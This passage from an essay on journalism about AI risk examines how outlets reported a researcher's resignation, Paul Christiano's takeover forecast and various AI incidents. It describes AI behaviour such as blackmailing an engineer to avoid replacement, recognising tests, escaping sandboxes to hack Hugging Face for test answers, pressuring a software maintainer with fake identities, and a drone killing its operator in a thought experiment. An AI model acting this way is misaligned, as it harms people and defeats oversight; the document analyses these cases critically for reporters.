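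The replies are good evidence that some senior people at Anthropic hold the belief Coxon described, because sincere people are the best authorities on their own beliefs. A sceptic might suspect the people who replied of advertising how powerful their product is, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Hubinger also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, which would be a strange thing to tell future shareholders in an advertisement.

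The replies are weaker evidence about "the people building AI" in general. That phrase covers thousands of employees at many companies, and the handful who chose to answer a famous post are not a representative sample. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", which is compatible with Coxon's claim but does not confirm it. A reporter could have asked more people, including some who had not posted anything, or looked for a survey.

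Coxon made the more specific claim that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press and "express fear privately". Confirming this would take a message, a recording or another person who had heard them. A colleague who calls the whole account broadly accurate may not have heard them. There is also some evidence against the claim, since AI companies have at times drawn attention to the threat in public, as the AP reported.

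Journalists should also take care when reporting that Amodei agreed with Coxon. paddo compared Coxon's posts with an essay that Amodei published on 12 September. Coxon wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, while Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training or technical progress. A headline saying that Anthropic's chief executive agreed with the man who had resigned would have been accurate about the danger but would have misled readers about how each man wanted to respond.

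In paddo's view, support from within the companies made Coxon's resignation a disclosure, and mattered more than how long he had worked at Anthropic. That seems right about what the staff believe, but his length of service still matters for any claim about what he saw the company do.

### What AI will do

Coxon's posts also include his own forecast that there would soon be superhuman systems able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. In support, he said that everyone had seen the progress in each of these areas and that it was not slowing down. Reporters can check this progress against published test results, but they cannot check whether it will continue until AI can hack anything. The passages that reporters quoted also don't explain how systems with these abilities would kill everyone.

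In the Axios interview, he said that models detect when researchers are testing them, and that this is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. His work put him in a good position to notice this, and other researchers can check it with their own experiments. If this is true, it is a reason to trust safety tests less, but it does not show what a model would do outside a test.

Mills ends by presenting Coxon as one of several insiders whose warnings about the end of humanity rest on what they have seen of the most capable AI. Coxon described seeing companies in a hurry and models that recognise when they are being tested. He inferred the end of humanity from those observations, and readers deserve to know that it is an inference. No reporting in September 2026 could have established whether it was correct.

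### Was there "zero evidence"?

Bode's charge of "zero evidence" was about sentient software, which the quoted posts do not mention. It still deserves an answer, because a fair reader could make the same charge about what Coxon did write.

Bode's charge is wrong about the beliefs of Anthropic's staff. Coxon's word was some evidence of them, and within days named colleagues had publicly confirmed much of what Coxon said. Bode has a better case about the company's conduct. Coxon had been there for a short time and had not seen the company compromise safety, so an accusation of reckless behaviour needed other support. Bode is also right that the posts gave readers almost nothing to judge how likely extinction was. Coxon pointed to rapid progress, which is relevant but far from enough to show that everyone will die.

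But Bode overstates his own case. He describes Coxon's main concern as a "documentably false" belief that software has become sentient, has slipped its leash, is improving itself and is thinking about killing everyone. These are separate claims. Coxon wrote that the companies were racing towards self-improvement, not that they had achieved it. The companies themselves reported that their models had broken out of test environments, which is very like slipping a leash. Bode even names a recent series of hacks by AI agents as the reason for Coxon's resignation. A columnist should call a claim documentably false only when there are documents that contradict it, and the companies' accounts of the escapes support the claim about the leash.

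Bode also questions Coxon's reliability because Coxon went on Fox News, praised President Trump as a dealmaker and agreed with him that doomsday scenarios about global warming were overplayed. It is reasonable to examine a source's record, because someone who is careless about climate science may be careless about other forecasts. A reader might therefore be slightly more cautious about Coxon's prediction. These remarks have no bearing on whether Hubinger agrees with him or when he joined Anthropic. Bode complains too that no journalist asked Coxon how he had voted, but the answer would not have confirmed or refuted any of Coxon's claims about AI.

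Other critics dismissed the whole week of coverage. *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (Prévost, 2026), published on the French media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, grouped a hack by a "civilisation" of machines, a supposed whistleblower's prophecy and probabilities of extinction as one great moment of media panic. All three may have received poor coverage, but each requires a different check. A reporter would check the hack in computer records, the whistleblower's story with his colleagues and employers, and the probabilities by asking how anyone had arrived at them. A failure in one case is therefore not evidence of failure in the others.

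### Paul Christiano's forecast

Reporters can confirm much less about a forecast that comes without a resignation or an accusation. Paul Christiano made such a forecast in Toronto in November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and called this his most important sentence.

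*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano at enough length to show what he meant by "takeover". AI systems with their own goals would be in charge on Earth as humans are now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would have as little chance as a private person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. He did not predict that everyone would die, so a reporter who changed "takeover" to "extinction" would be reporting a different prediction.

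A week later he gave more figures in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published with a transcript as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The figures are easy to mix up because they concern different events, periods and conditions.

| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" | Wells |
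| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Closer to 10% than to 1% | Patel |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% | Patel |
| Superintelligence exists | One year | Development does not slow down | Perhaps one in three | Patel |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is a fair summary, though it simplifies what Christiano said. He had only a rough idea of the number and was choosing between 10 percent and 1 percent. He was also talking about the twelve months after the interview, but some readers will take "next year" to mean 2027.

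A reporter can test whether Christiano's estimates are consistent. If the risk of takeover at full speed is 50 percent over three years and the same in each year, the chance of getting through one year without a takeover is the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. The yearly risk is then about 21 percent, which agrees with "significantly more than 10%". Christiano said that much of the risk lay further out, so his figure for the first year should be somewhat lower than 21 percent, which his wording allows. The test shows only that he was consistent across two occasions, not that he was right.

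The reasons Christiano gave are easier to investigate. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Mathematicians can read these results and computers can check some of the proofs, so a reporter need not rely on his word. He also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both companies' systems to take most of their work on algorithms. The companies can confirm or deny that, and Patel mentioned researchers who had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. Confirmation would support Christiano's argument that the companies should stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, but it would be much weaker evidence that AI systems will seize power.

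In the second lecture he described one way they might keep it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him as saying that a system working against human control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble. This argument is about how people behave in a crisis, so a reporter could ask historians of coups or emergency planning officials about it, as well as AI researchers.

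Calling Christiano an "OpenAI board member" is accurate, but it may lead readers to think that OpenAI shares his estimate or has shown him secret evidence for it. Constantin addresses the first possibility directly below the headline by saying that Christiano spoke as a private citizen. A reporter could address the second by asking Christiano whether anything he had seen as a board member had changed his estimate.

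Some of Christiano's forecasts will be easier to judge than others. He gave perhaps a one in three chance that superintelligence would exist within a year. A sceptic might put that chance at 2 percent. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, the result will favour Christiano's estimate by a factor of about 17. If it does not, the result will favour the sceptic's by about 1.5. Neither outcome would settle the argument about takeover, but readers would learn something about both people's judgment, provided that the reporter had asked them beforehand what would count as superintelligence. They would need a more exact definition than Christiano's "much better than humans at almost everything". Journalists who publish a forecast could set a date to return to it.

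Journalists still need to check ordinary facts when the subject is the end of human control. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* dates the lectures 9 to 11 November, but the caption to Newsweek's photograph of Christiano puts him there on 11 October. The mistake is harmless, and anyone could have caught it without knowing how a language model works. Forbes Australia's introduction to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) refers to "our rapidly collapsing safety timeline", which presents a forecaster's conclusion as established fact in the publication's own voice. That conclusion is much harder to check than a date.

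### How much a reporter has to understand

Many people think that reporters get science wrong because they don't know enough about it. They most often cite the coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which Fairbank retells. In 1998 the physician Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Scientists paid it little attention, because the evidence was poor and they already agreed that vaccines were safe. By 2005 British and American journalists were presenting the link as a matter of legitimate scientific debate, based mostly on Wakefield's claims and the testimony of worried parents. Some parents refused the vaccine, and measles outbreaks followed.

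Thomas Patterson, who studies political reporting, blamed such failures on a "knowledge deficit". Reporters who don't understand a subject cannot tell which source is right, so they quote both sides, and audiences hear the most powerful people instead of the most accurate. He proposed teaching reporters the subject in advance. Others had already drawn a similar lesson from the coverage of creationism in American schools, and advised editors to be wary of giving the story to a reporter new to evolution.

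Fairbank thinks this asks for the wrong thing. Reporters can't be expected to be scientists, any more than food critics have to be chefs, and no one could practise all the sciences that a science reporter covers. Knowing a lot of facts wouldn't be enough either. A reporter could memorise everything published about the MMR vaccine and still not know which findings were solid, or what to ask Wakefield. Reporters also usually learn the facts of a story by reporting it, so it makes little sense to demand that they know them beforehand. And in a developing science there may be no settled facts to know.

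Fairbank thinks journalists need to be able to check scientific facts, which means working out which source has authority on which point, comparing sources, and explaining why they differ. The journalist Brian Deer exposed Wakefield largely in this way. He began with Wakefield's undisclosed conflicts of interest, talked to other scientists and to people who had taken part in the study, and collected some 16,000 documents and recordings. Deer was an experienced reporter on health and medicine, so the case doesn't show that specialist knowledge is useless, but much of what he found was evidence of misconduct that a persistent reporter could recognise.

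The MMR story is an imperfect guide to AI because scientists already agreed about vaccines, and a careful reporter could find that out and say so. There is no comparable agreement about AI catastrophe. Fairbank's other example, long COVID, is closer. When the illness was new, medical tests often missed it and patients' accounts conflicted with their records. Guidance advised reporters to treat patients as authorities on what the illness was like, but not necessarily on its cause. Coxon is in a similar position. He is a good source on what it was like to work at Anthropic and why he left, but his view of what AI will do by 2030 is one of many.

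Still, reporters need some understanding of a subject to decide who has authority on it. The Norwegian journalist Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, a paper for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, admits that reporters often lack the competence to assess directly whether experts' claims are valid. He reached this conclusion while covering COVID-19, when research was often weak and scientists often disagreed. He cites scholars who find that journalists tend to rely on their sources without verifying what they say, so long as nothing contradicts it. Reporters who do this are treating a quotation as evidence for the claim it contains.

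Time also describes how experts can gain credibility by appearing in the news, while the news gains credibility by quoting them. This is a problem for Fairbank's method, which relies on several independent sources. Suppose a reporter supports Coxon's warning with Hubinger's reply, Hinton's remark on *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable, and Christiano's lecture. The reporter has cited four people, but Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company, Hinton was commenting on Hubinger's number, and Christiano was speaking in Hinton's series. Their opinions may all be sincere and well informed, but the reporter would have to find out how each person formed their opinion before counting them as four separate confirmations.

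What the paper calls meta expertise would help here. It is the ability to judge who qualifies as an expert without being one, and it includes recognising where someone's expertise ends. During the pandemic, epidemiologists knew more than other people about slowing a virus, but they had no special knowledge of how much freedom was worth giving up for it. The same distinction applies to Christiano's forecast and his call for companies to stop improving their algorithms. His experience is a reason to take his view of the technology seriously. But whether the benefits of going ahead would justify the risk is partly a question of values, and a reporter should not treat his answer to that question as expert knowledge.

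In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Émile Torres (2026), a critic of the AI industry, says journalists should be able to answer seven questions, ideally from memory, before they cover the race to build superintelligence, the claim that it could kill everyone, proposals to slow the research, or the need for more work on AI safety. Torres calls this the "bare minimum". The questions are more about the history of ideas than computer science. The first is what the acronym TESCREAL means. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Torres regards these overlapping movements as a single worldview whose adherents hope to replace or transform humanity and fill the universe with digital beings. Torres also argues that every major company in the race grew directly out of this worldview. The second question is what people in the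 movement mean by an "existential risk".

Some of this would help. A reporter who knows that several sources belong to the same intellectual community will be slower to treat them as independent. One who knows that "existential risk" is a technical term won't assume it always means extinction. Torres also has relevant experience, having been active in the movement from 2009 to 2019.

But the list mixes facts a reporter can look up with conclusions that are open to dispute. According to Torres, an existential risk is essentially anything that would prevent a "cosmic posthuman utopia". Bostrom's original 2002 paper defines it as a threat that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Torres may be right about the kind of potential Bostrom had in mind, but that is an interpretation, and a reporter who had memorised Torres's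 answer without reading the paper would not know that. Torres is a good source on what members of the movement believed in those years, but a weaker one on why the companies' founders started them. For that, a reporter would want letters, early documents and people who were present. Torres also names Coxon as a member of the movement, and a reporter should ask how anyone knows that before repeating it.

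Torres also predicts a catastrophe, writing that our species will "almost certainly" die out if companies build a superintelligence that shares the TESCREAL worldview. Nobody can confirm this prediction or Christiano's in advance, so a reporter should ask Torres, as well as Christiano, what the claim means, what present facts support it, and what would count against it.

Fairbank's standard requires less knowledge at the start than Torres's, but it is still demanding. A reporter who had never heard of pretraining could have learned in one phone call that Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and that other people worked on making them safe. But she would first have had to suspect that the difference mattered. Fact-checkers guard against missing such things by calling a specialist on background before publication to ask whether the story leaves out anything important. A reporter with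 an hour to file may have time for only one such call. It should probably go to someone who knows the technology and does not work for the company in the story, and the most useful question may be what that person would have asked Coxon.

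## Quoting a claim without vouching for it

A reporter who cannot confirm a forecast can still truthfully report that someone made it. Attributing a claim means reporting that a named source made it, without asserting it oneself. To assert a claim is to present it as true in one's own voice and to take responsibility for it if it turns out to be false. The sentence "A researcher said that AI will kill everyone by 2030" is true if the researcher said it, even if the forecast is wrong. The same goes for "An executive said that AI is under control". A reporter can therefore write only true sentences and still leave readers believing something false.

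### Getting the attribution right

"X said p" is itself an assertion, so a reporter has to check it. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story in The Straits Times, puts "playing with our lives" in quotation marks in its headline and first sentence, but later quotes Coxon's post as "gambling with our lives". The two phrases mean much the same, but readers expect quotation marks to enclose a source's exact words. The story also dates a blog post by OpenAI's chief scientist to 13 September, although the story was last updated on 9 September. An AI-generated summary at the top says Anthropic admitted that it lacks a clear plan to control superintelligent AI, but the story attributes this to a post on X by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, and an employee's post is not a company statement.

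Attributions are easiest to get wrong when one person reports what others think. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely believe it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) turns this into Coxon's own warning, and The National put "AI could kill us all" in quotation marks in front of his name. Coxon does seem to share the fear, since he added that no other human activity is as dangerous, so the headlines are not badly unfair to him. But they replace a claim about what his colleagues believe, which reporters could check by asking them, with one that nobody can check.

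A paraphrase can change the claim it reports. The AP report that Fortune published kept the reference to other people's beliefs but weakened "the people building AI" to "some working on AI development" and "kill us all" to "threaten human life". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) opened by telling Axios readers that three Anthropic researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon had written "by the end of the decade" and Samuel Marks "in the next few years", but Hubinger's estimate was for "the next decade", which runs to 2036.

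### The argument that a quotation is enough

Suppose the reporter gets all of this right. Many journalists would say that she has then done her duty. One of them was the journalist behind a scandalous story about the British politician David Cameron, who admitted to having no evidence for it. In Cardiff University's *Responsibilities of the Media* (2020), an essay on whether journalists are responsible for publishing the truth, she defends herself by saying that "we merely reported the account that the source gave us" and that others could decide whether to believe it. The argument has four premises:

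1. A journalist who writes "X said p" asserts only that X said p.
2. X did say p, and the journalist has checked this.
3. Journalists owe their audience evidence only for what they assert.
4. Readers can judge for themselves whether p is true.

If all four hold, the journalist has met her evidential duty. The first is true of the words on the page, and careful work can make the second true, but the other two are much harder to defend.

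### What a quotation conveys

Simion (2016) disputes the third premise in *Epistemic Norms and ‘He Said/She Said’ Reporting*, arguing that a speaker needs justification for what she implies as well as for what she says. In private conversation it can be unfair to hold people to this, because listeners may guess wrongly at what they meant. But people know that news is meant to give them the available information on matters that concern them, within the limits of space and time. So when a reporter quotes someone on a question of fact, the audience may assume that the quotation helps to answer the question and that the reporter has nothing better to offer in the time available.

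Simion's main example is from August 2009, when the American politician Sarah Palin wrote that President Obama's health plan would make sick people stand before a "death panel" of bureaucrats. The plan contained nothing of the kind. More than 60 percent of mainstream American outlets reported only her claim and a denial from the other side. In a poll a month later, 30 percent of respondents believed that the legislation would create death panels, and the belief was more common among people following the debate very closely. This doesn't prove that the style of reporting caused the belief, since opponents of the plan may have followed the debate most closely. Still, a reporter with a few days could have read the proposals. If she offered only the two quotations, she would falsely imply that she could find out nothing more. She would also imply that the quotations help settle the matter, although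 both speakers had a strong interest in misleading her.

Simion makes an exception for urgent news. If an engineer calls to say that the main bridge in town is about to collapse, and the only other expert the reporter can reach disagrees, the reporter should broadcast both opinions immediately. The reporter may still be to blame for not having better sources, and so may a news outlet's owner who pays for only one reporter.

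People warned about a bridge can stay off it that same day, but few readers could act that quickly on Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, even though it sounds at least as urgent. Checking was also quick. Axios published its first story about Coxon on the morning of 9 September and, about thirteen hours later, Mills's interview, in which he said what he had and had not seen. Most outlets could have waited for answers like these, or added them the next day.

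Simion's argument is about present facts and leaves predictions out. When a reporter quotes a forecast of extinction, the implied message that nobody can say anything more definite may be correct. It is rarely correct about the forecaster's job, access and reasons. The press critic Jay Rosen draws the line in a similar place. In PressThink's *He Said, She Said Journalism* (2009), he defines the practice by five conditions:

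- There is a public dispute.
- The dispute makes news.
- The reporter makes no real attempt to assess the competing claims.
- The means to assess at least some of them exist.
- The symmetry of the two sides puts the reporter in the middle.

Because of the fourth condition, a reporter isn't guilty of he said, she said journalism for quoting two forecasts that nobody can test, but is guilty of it for quoting two accounts of what a published safety report contains without opening the report.

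*The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* argues that it is fair to blame news organisations even for conclusions that readers draw on their own, because those conclusions are entirely predictable. Ordinary listeners seem to take a similar view. In *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, Mahr and Csibra (2021) gave people statements that came with claims such as "I saw it" or "Somebody told me". The more believable participants found a statement, the more responsible they held the speaker if it proved false, whatever source the speaker had given. The result suggests that naming a source does not by itself free a speaker from responsibility, although the statements were not news reports.

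Bode takes this line of thought too far when he accuses the press of falsely telling the public that software had become as aware as a human being and was about to kill everyone. He is right that outlets are responsible for the impression they leave, even if they only quoted people. But he would have to show that the coverage left the impression he describes, and the AFP story, for one, contains nothing about awareness.

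### Whether readers can judge the rest

Cardiff University's essay rejects the fourth premise by comparing journalists to doctors. A doctor doesn't list possible diagnoses and leave the patient to choose, because the patient depends on the doctor's expertise. The comparison is weaker for AI, since few reporters are experts on it and no expert can say for certain what it will do. But readers still depend on reporters, who can telephone Anthropic when readers cannot. Linehan (2026) complains in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in The Irish Times, that coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". A reporter who only quotes people leaves readers to work out whom to believe.

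Readers often use a source's name to decide whose side to take. In the experiment in *Processing political misinformation*, some participants saw statements attributed to Donald Trump and others saw the same statements without a source. Republicans who supported him believed the statements more when they were attributed to him, and Democrats believed them less, whether the statements were true or false. Trump is an unusually divisive source, but a reader who already loves or hates AI companies may react to "an Anthropic researcher said" in much the same way.

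*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports that people gave more credit to experts and reliable news sources than to laypeople and dubious ones. But having seen a statement before made it seem truer, whatever its source. A reader who sees "AI could kill us all" in ten headlines may find the claim more believable by the tenth, even if all ten go back to one man's post.

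Headlines sometimes omit who is making a claim. The headline of Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, names nobody, though it adds "if the worst fears come true". Scribner begins by saying that AI researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. The word "acknowledged" commits Axios to the claim because it implies that the claim is true. "Non-zero" makes the claim so weak that few would deny it, but a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that insiders had finally admitted a serious danger. Scribner explains later that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

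Other outlets chose words with different effects. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) uses "claims", which hints at doubt. ABC7 in Los Angeles ran the AP story under a headline in which the researcher "resigns with warning". People usually speak of a warning when they think there may be something to fear. "Said" and "wrote" leave open whether the claim is true, and they are nearly always accurate.

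### When the news is that someone said it

The best defence of neutral reporting is that a statement can be news whether or not it is true. VandeHei and Allen told their readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". They published them because they thought people, especially members of Congress, needed to know that AI's creators thought a catastrophe was possible.

Simion accepts that a statement can be news for what it reveals about the speaker, but only if readers know, or the reporter tells them, whether it is true. That seems right for Palin, because her claim reveals little about her honesty or judgment until readers know it was false. It seems too strict for insiders. If an airline's chief engineer said she would not fly on its newest plane, passengers would want to hear about it before anyone had established whether the plane was safe. Similarly, if people believe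 the technology they are developing might kill everyone and carry on, that is important information about them, even if they are wrong about the risk. Silence from journalists would not have helped either, because more than 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts. Simion says of the bridge that once rumours are all over the internet, people turn to established news organisations to find out what is going on.

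Neutral reporting can also restrain reporters. The writer Scott Rosenberg, commenting on Rosen's essay, recalled that the old formula forced him to give at least some space to views he disagreed with. A technology reporter who thinks fears of extinction are silly, or who strongly shares them, could benefit from that discipline. But neutrality also lets reporters avoid hard judgments. Rosen quotes Paul Taylor, a former Washington Post reporter, on writing stories down the middle: "Yes, I am seeking truth. But I'm also seeking refuge."

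The defence works only while the story is about what people believe. VandeHei and Allen went on to say that, since insiders see unreleased models, it "seems reckless not to take them seriously". They had talked with dozens of people at the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Those conversations, like the replies to Coxon's posts, are better evidence that the fear is sincere than that it is justified. The two also assured readers that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat, a few paragraphs after quoting Marks's view that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Perhaps by "imminent" they meant "within months", but readers would have been better off with Marks's words alone.

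### Three sentences about Jacob Coxon

The AFP story quotes Coxon's sentence about what the people building AI believe and adds "he said in a post on X". A reader can reasonably infer that Coxon wrote this in public and that AFP considered him worth hearing, but not that his colleagues agree or that AI is likely to kill anyone.

The AP introduced its summary of Coxon's complaint by describing him as someone "who said he spent three years doing research at both Anthropic and OpenAI". Readers may infer that he claims inside knowledge of both companies. The AP sensibly attributed this background to him, because neither he nor the companies had replied to its questions. AFP gave his work history in its own voice, so its readers could fairly assume that someone had confirmed it. Mills's interview covered what Coxon saw at work, but neither of these descriptions does.

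Mills's closing line, by contrast, describes Coxon as one of several people who have seen AI at its most capable up close and are now warning that "what they saw could end humanity as we know it". The word "warning" still attributes the claim of danger to them. But Axios itself asserts that they have seen AI's peak capabilities, and "what they saw" presents the threat as something they witnessed. A reader may infer that Axios knows which systems Coxon worked with, and that he observed one that could end humanity. The interview supports neither inference. Coxon's observation that models recognise tests does not show that any of them could end humanity.

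A more accurate ending would have been slightly longer: "Coxon, who helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, believes that AI could end humanity. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expects competition to make companies careless." It would have been less exciting, but readers could have distinguished his experience from his prediction.

### When attribution is enough

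Attribution is enough when three conditions hold:

1. Readers have reason to care that this person said it, even if it turns out to be false.
2. The reporter has checked the words, who said them, and whose belief they describe.
3. The story includes what the reporter could find out in the time available about the speaker's basis and about whether the claim is true, or tells readers that nobody can know yet.

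The story about Cameron fails the first condition, because hardly anyone would care about an anonymous source's tale unless it were true. The coverage of Palin's claim about death panels meets the first two conditions but fails the third. In an emergency, a reporter may publish before meeting the third condition, as long as she says what she hasn't checked and goes back to check it.

The rule applies equally to people who say there is little to fear. Scribner lists several well-known estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 percent, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Scribner gives no reasons for either estimate, so readers can do little except pick the person they prefer. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent comes with his remark that anyone who offers such a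 number is "really just making a wild guess". Readers can learn more about how to take the number from that remark than from Hinton's Nobel prize.

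## Reporting tests, simulations and real incidents

Even a correctly attributed statement misleads readers if they can't tell what the source is describing. "An AI killed its operator" might refer to an officer's thought experiment, a simulation or a real person's death.

In a thought experiment, someone reasons about what an AI system would do without running one. In a simulation, a system runs in an artificial setting where its actions affect nobody outside. Some simulations imitate ordinary use. Researchers also design tests to provoke a particular behaviour by creating circumstances in which it is likely to appear. In a real incident, the system's actions affect people or their property, whatever its operators intended.

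| What happened | What it can show about risk | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | A danger follows from certain assumptions | Whether any real system fits the assumptions |
| Simulation of ordinary use | How often a system misbehaves in settings like the simulated one | Whether the setting is realistic enough |
| Test built to provoke a behaviour | A system is capable of the behaviour under known conditions | How often those conditions arise elsewhere |
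| Event in the world | The behaviour can get past real safeguards | How often it will recur, and how much worse it could get |

An episode may fit more than one of these descriptions. The incidents of summer 2026 began as tests and ended on other people's computers.

### The drone and its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference in London. The Irish Times (2023) reported on 2 June that he described a simulated test in which an AI-powered drone earned points for destroying threats, but a human operator sometimes told it to hold back. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," he said. Later in his story, according to PolitiFact, the system learned not to kill the operator and destroyed the operator's communication tower instead.

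The story came from the Royal Aeronautical Society's report on the conference, which it hosted. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton had admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, he also said that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to. The War Zone, which had likened the anecdote to the *Terminator* films, updated its story with the correction.

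The reporters had a better excuse than most, because Hamilton had said the words and few people could have had more authority on what the Air Force had tested. But his authority was also a reason to ask him or the Air Force when the test took place and what software it used. Either question would probably have exposed the mistake. A journalist's comment piece that week, Fast Company Middle East's *POV*, blamed tiredness and the pressure to publish quickly, but Hamilton had given the talk in May and the story could have waited another day.

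The story still had value after the correction, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a drone earns one point for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three. An obedient drone earns seven points, while one that kills the operator and then destroys every site earns ten. If the designers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, a drone can still earn ten by first destroying the tower that carries the operator's orders. A drone that escapes control may therefore get the highest score unless the designers penalise every way of escaping.

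That is a real difficulty in designing AI systems. Still, the arithmetic does not show whether an actual drone would discover either method, or whether any air force would score one in this way. If the simulation had taken place, readers would have known that at least one system had found the method in a simulator. The correction removed that evidence but did not affect the argument.

### The blackmail study

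Anthropic's blackmail tests put real AI models in made-up companies. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes the original scenario from the Claude 4 system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In these scenarios, the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

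The full study of June 2025 tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which could read company email and act without asking anyone. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of up to 96 percent and said that, in extreme scenarios, models made choices that could lead to a person's death. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers said leading models would normally refuse harmful requests but sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage when they could not meet their goals ethically.

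The 96 percent is the highest rate in a situation that the researchers designed. It is not the share of AI models that blackmail people, or the chance that an office assistant will. To estimate how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use, we would also need to know how often a model faces replacement, holds a damaging secret and has no better way to reach its goal. If, for illustration, this happened once in ten million uses, a 96 percent rate would mean 96 cases of blackmail in every billion uses. That is very rare, but it might still be too many. The test can't show how often these circumstances arise, because the researchers created them.

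Some retellings left out the set-up. In the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, the director Daniel Roher asks whether anyone had taught the model to do this. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, replies, "No, it learned to do that on its own." The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects to this exchange in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*.

Ladish's answer is defensible if it means that nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone. But many viewers will think the behaviour appeared without any help, when the researchers had written the emails about the affair and the replacement and left the model few alternatives. Roher could have cleared this up by asking what the researchers had done to get the result.

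Weiss-Blatt writes that the researchers went through hundreds of prompts and made sure that blackmail would be the default. She cites an earlier fact-check, but a reporter who wants to repeat the number should look for it in Anthropic's own account. Her claim would matter if it were right, since trying many scenarios and keeping the one that most often produces blackmail raises the reported rate. The rate would still be correct for that scenario, but it would be an even worse guide to any other.

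Drew Spartz, a video maker, told an audience of other video makers that his film about the study had flopped until he replaced the word "blackmail" in its title with "murder". It then reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. He took the idea from a detail in Anthropic's paper, but nobody died in the study, and anyone who saw only the title could think that somebody had. Adding "simulated" would have prevented this. The newspaper's own summary slightly understates the behaviour. It describes a chatbot that "suggested it could resort to blackmail", whereas the system card describes attempts at blackmail.

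### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that models had acted against outsiders during tests of their hacking ability. All three had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The cases otherwise differ in ways that matter when judging the danger.

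OpenAI had not given its models direct access to the internet, but they got it by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). In a longer account published in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and described the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations, mostly through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The models' instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

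In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI had deliberately left internet access open. The agent invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that the incident had harmed anyone.

These cases are easy to confuse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, first told Fortune's readers that Claude models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment, then correctly explained the configuration mistake further down. Anthropic had written that the models used an open path and never deliberately tried to escape. Only OpenAI's models broke out, so only OpenAI's account is evidence against what Bode wrote about AI slipping its leash.

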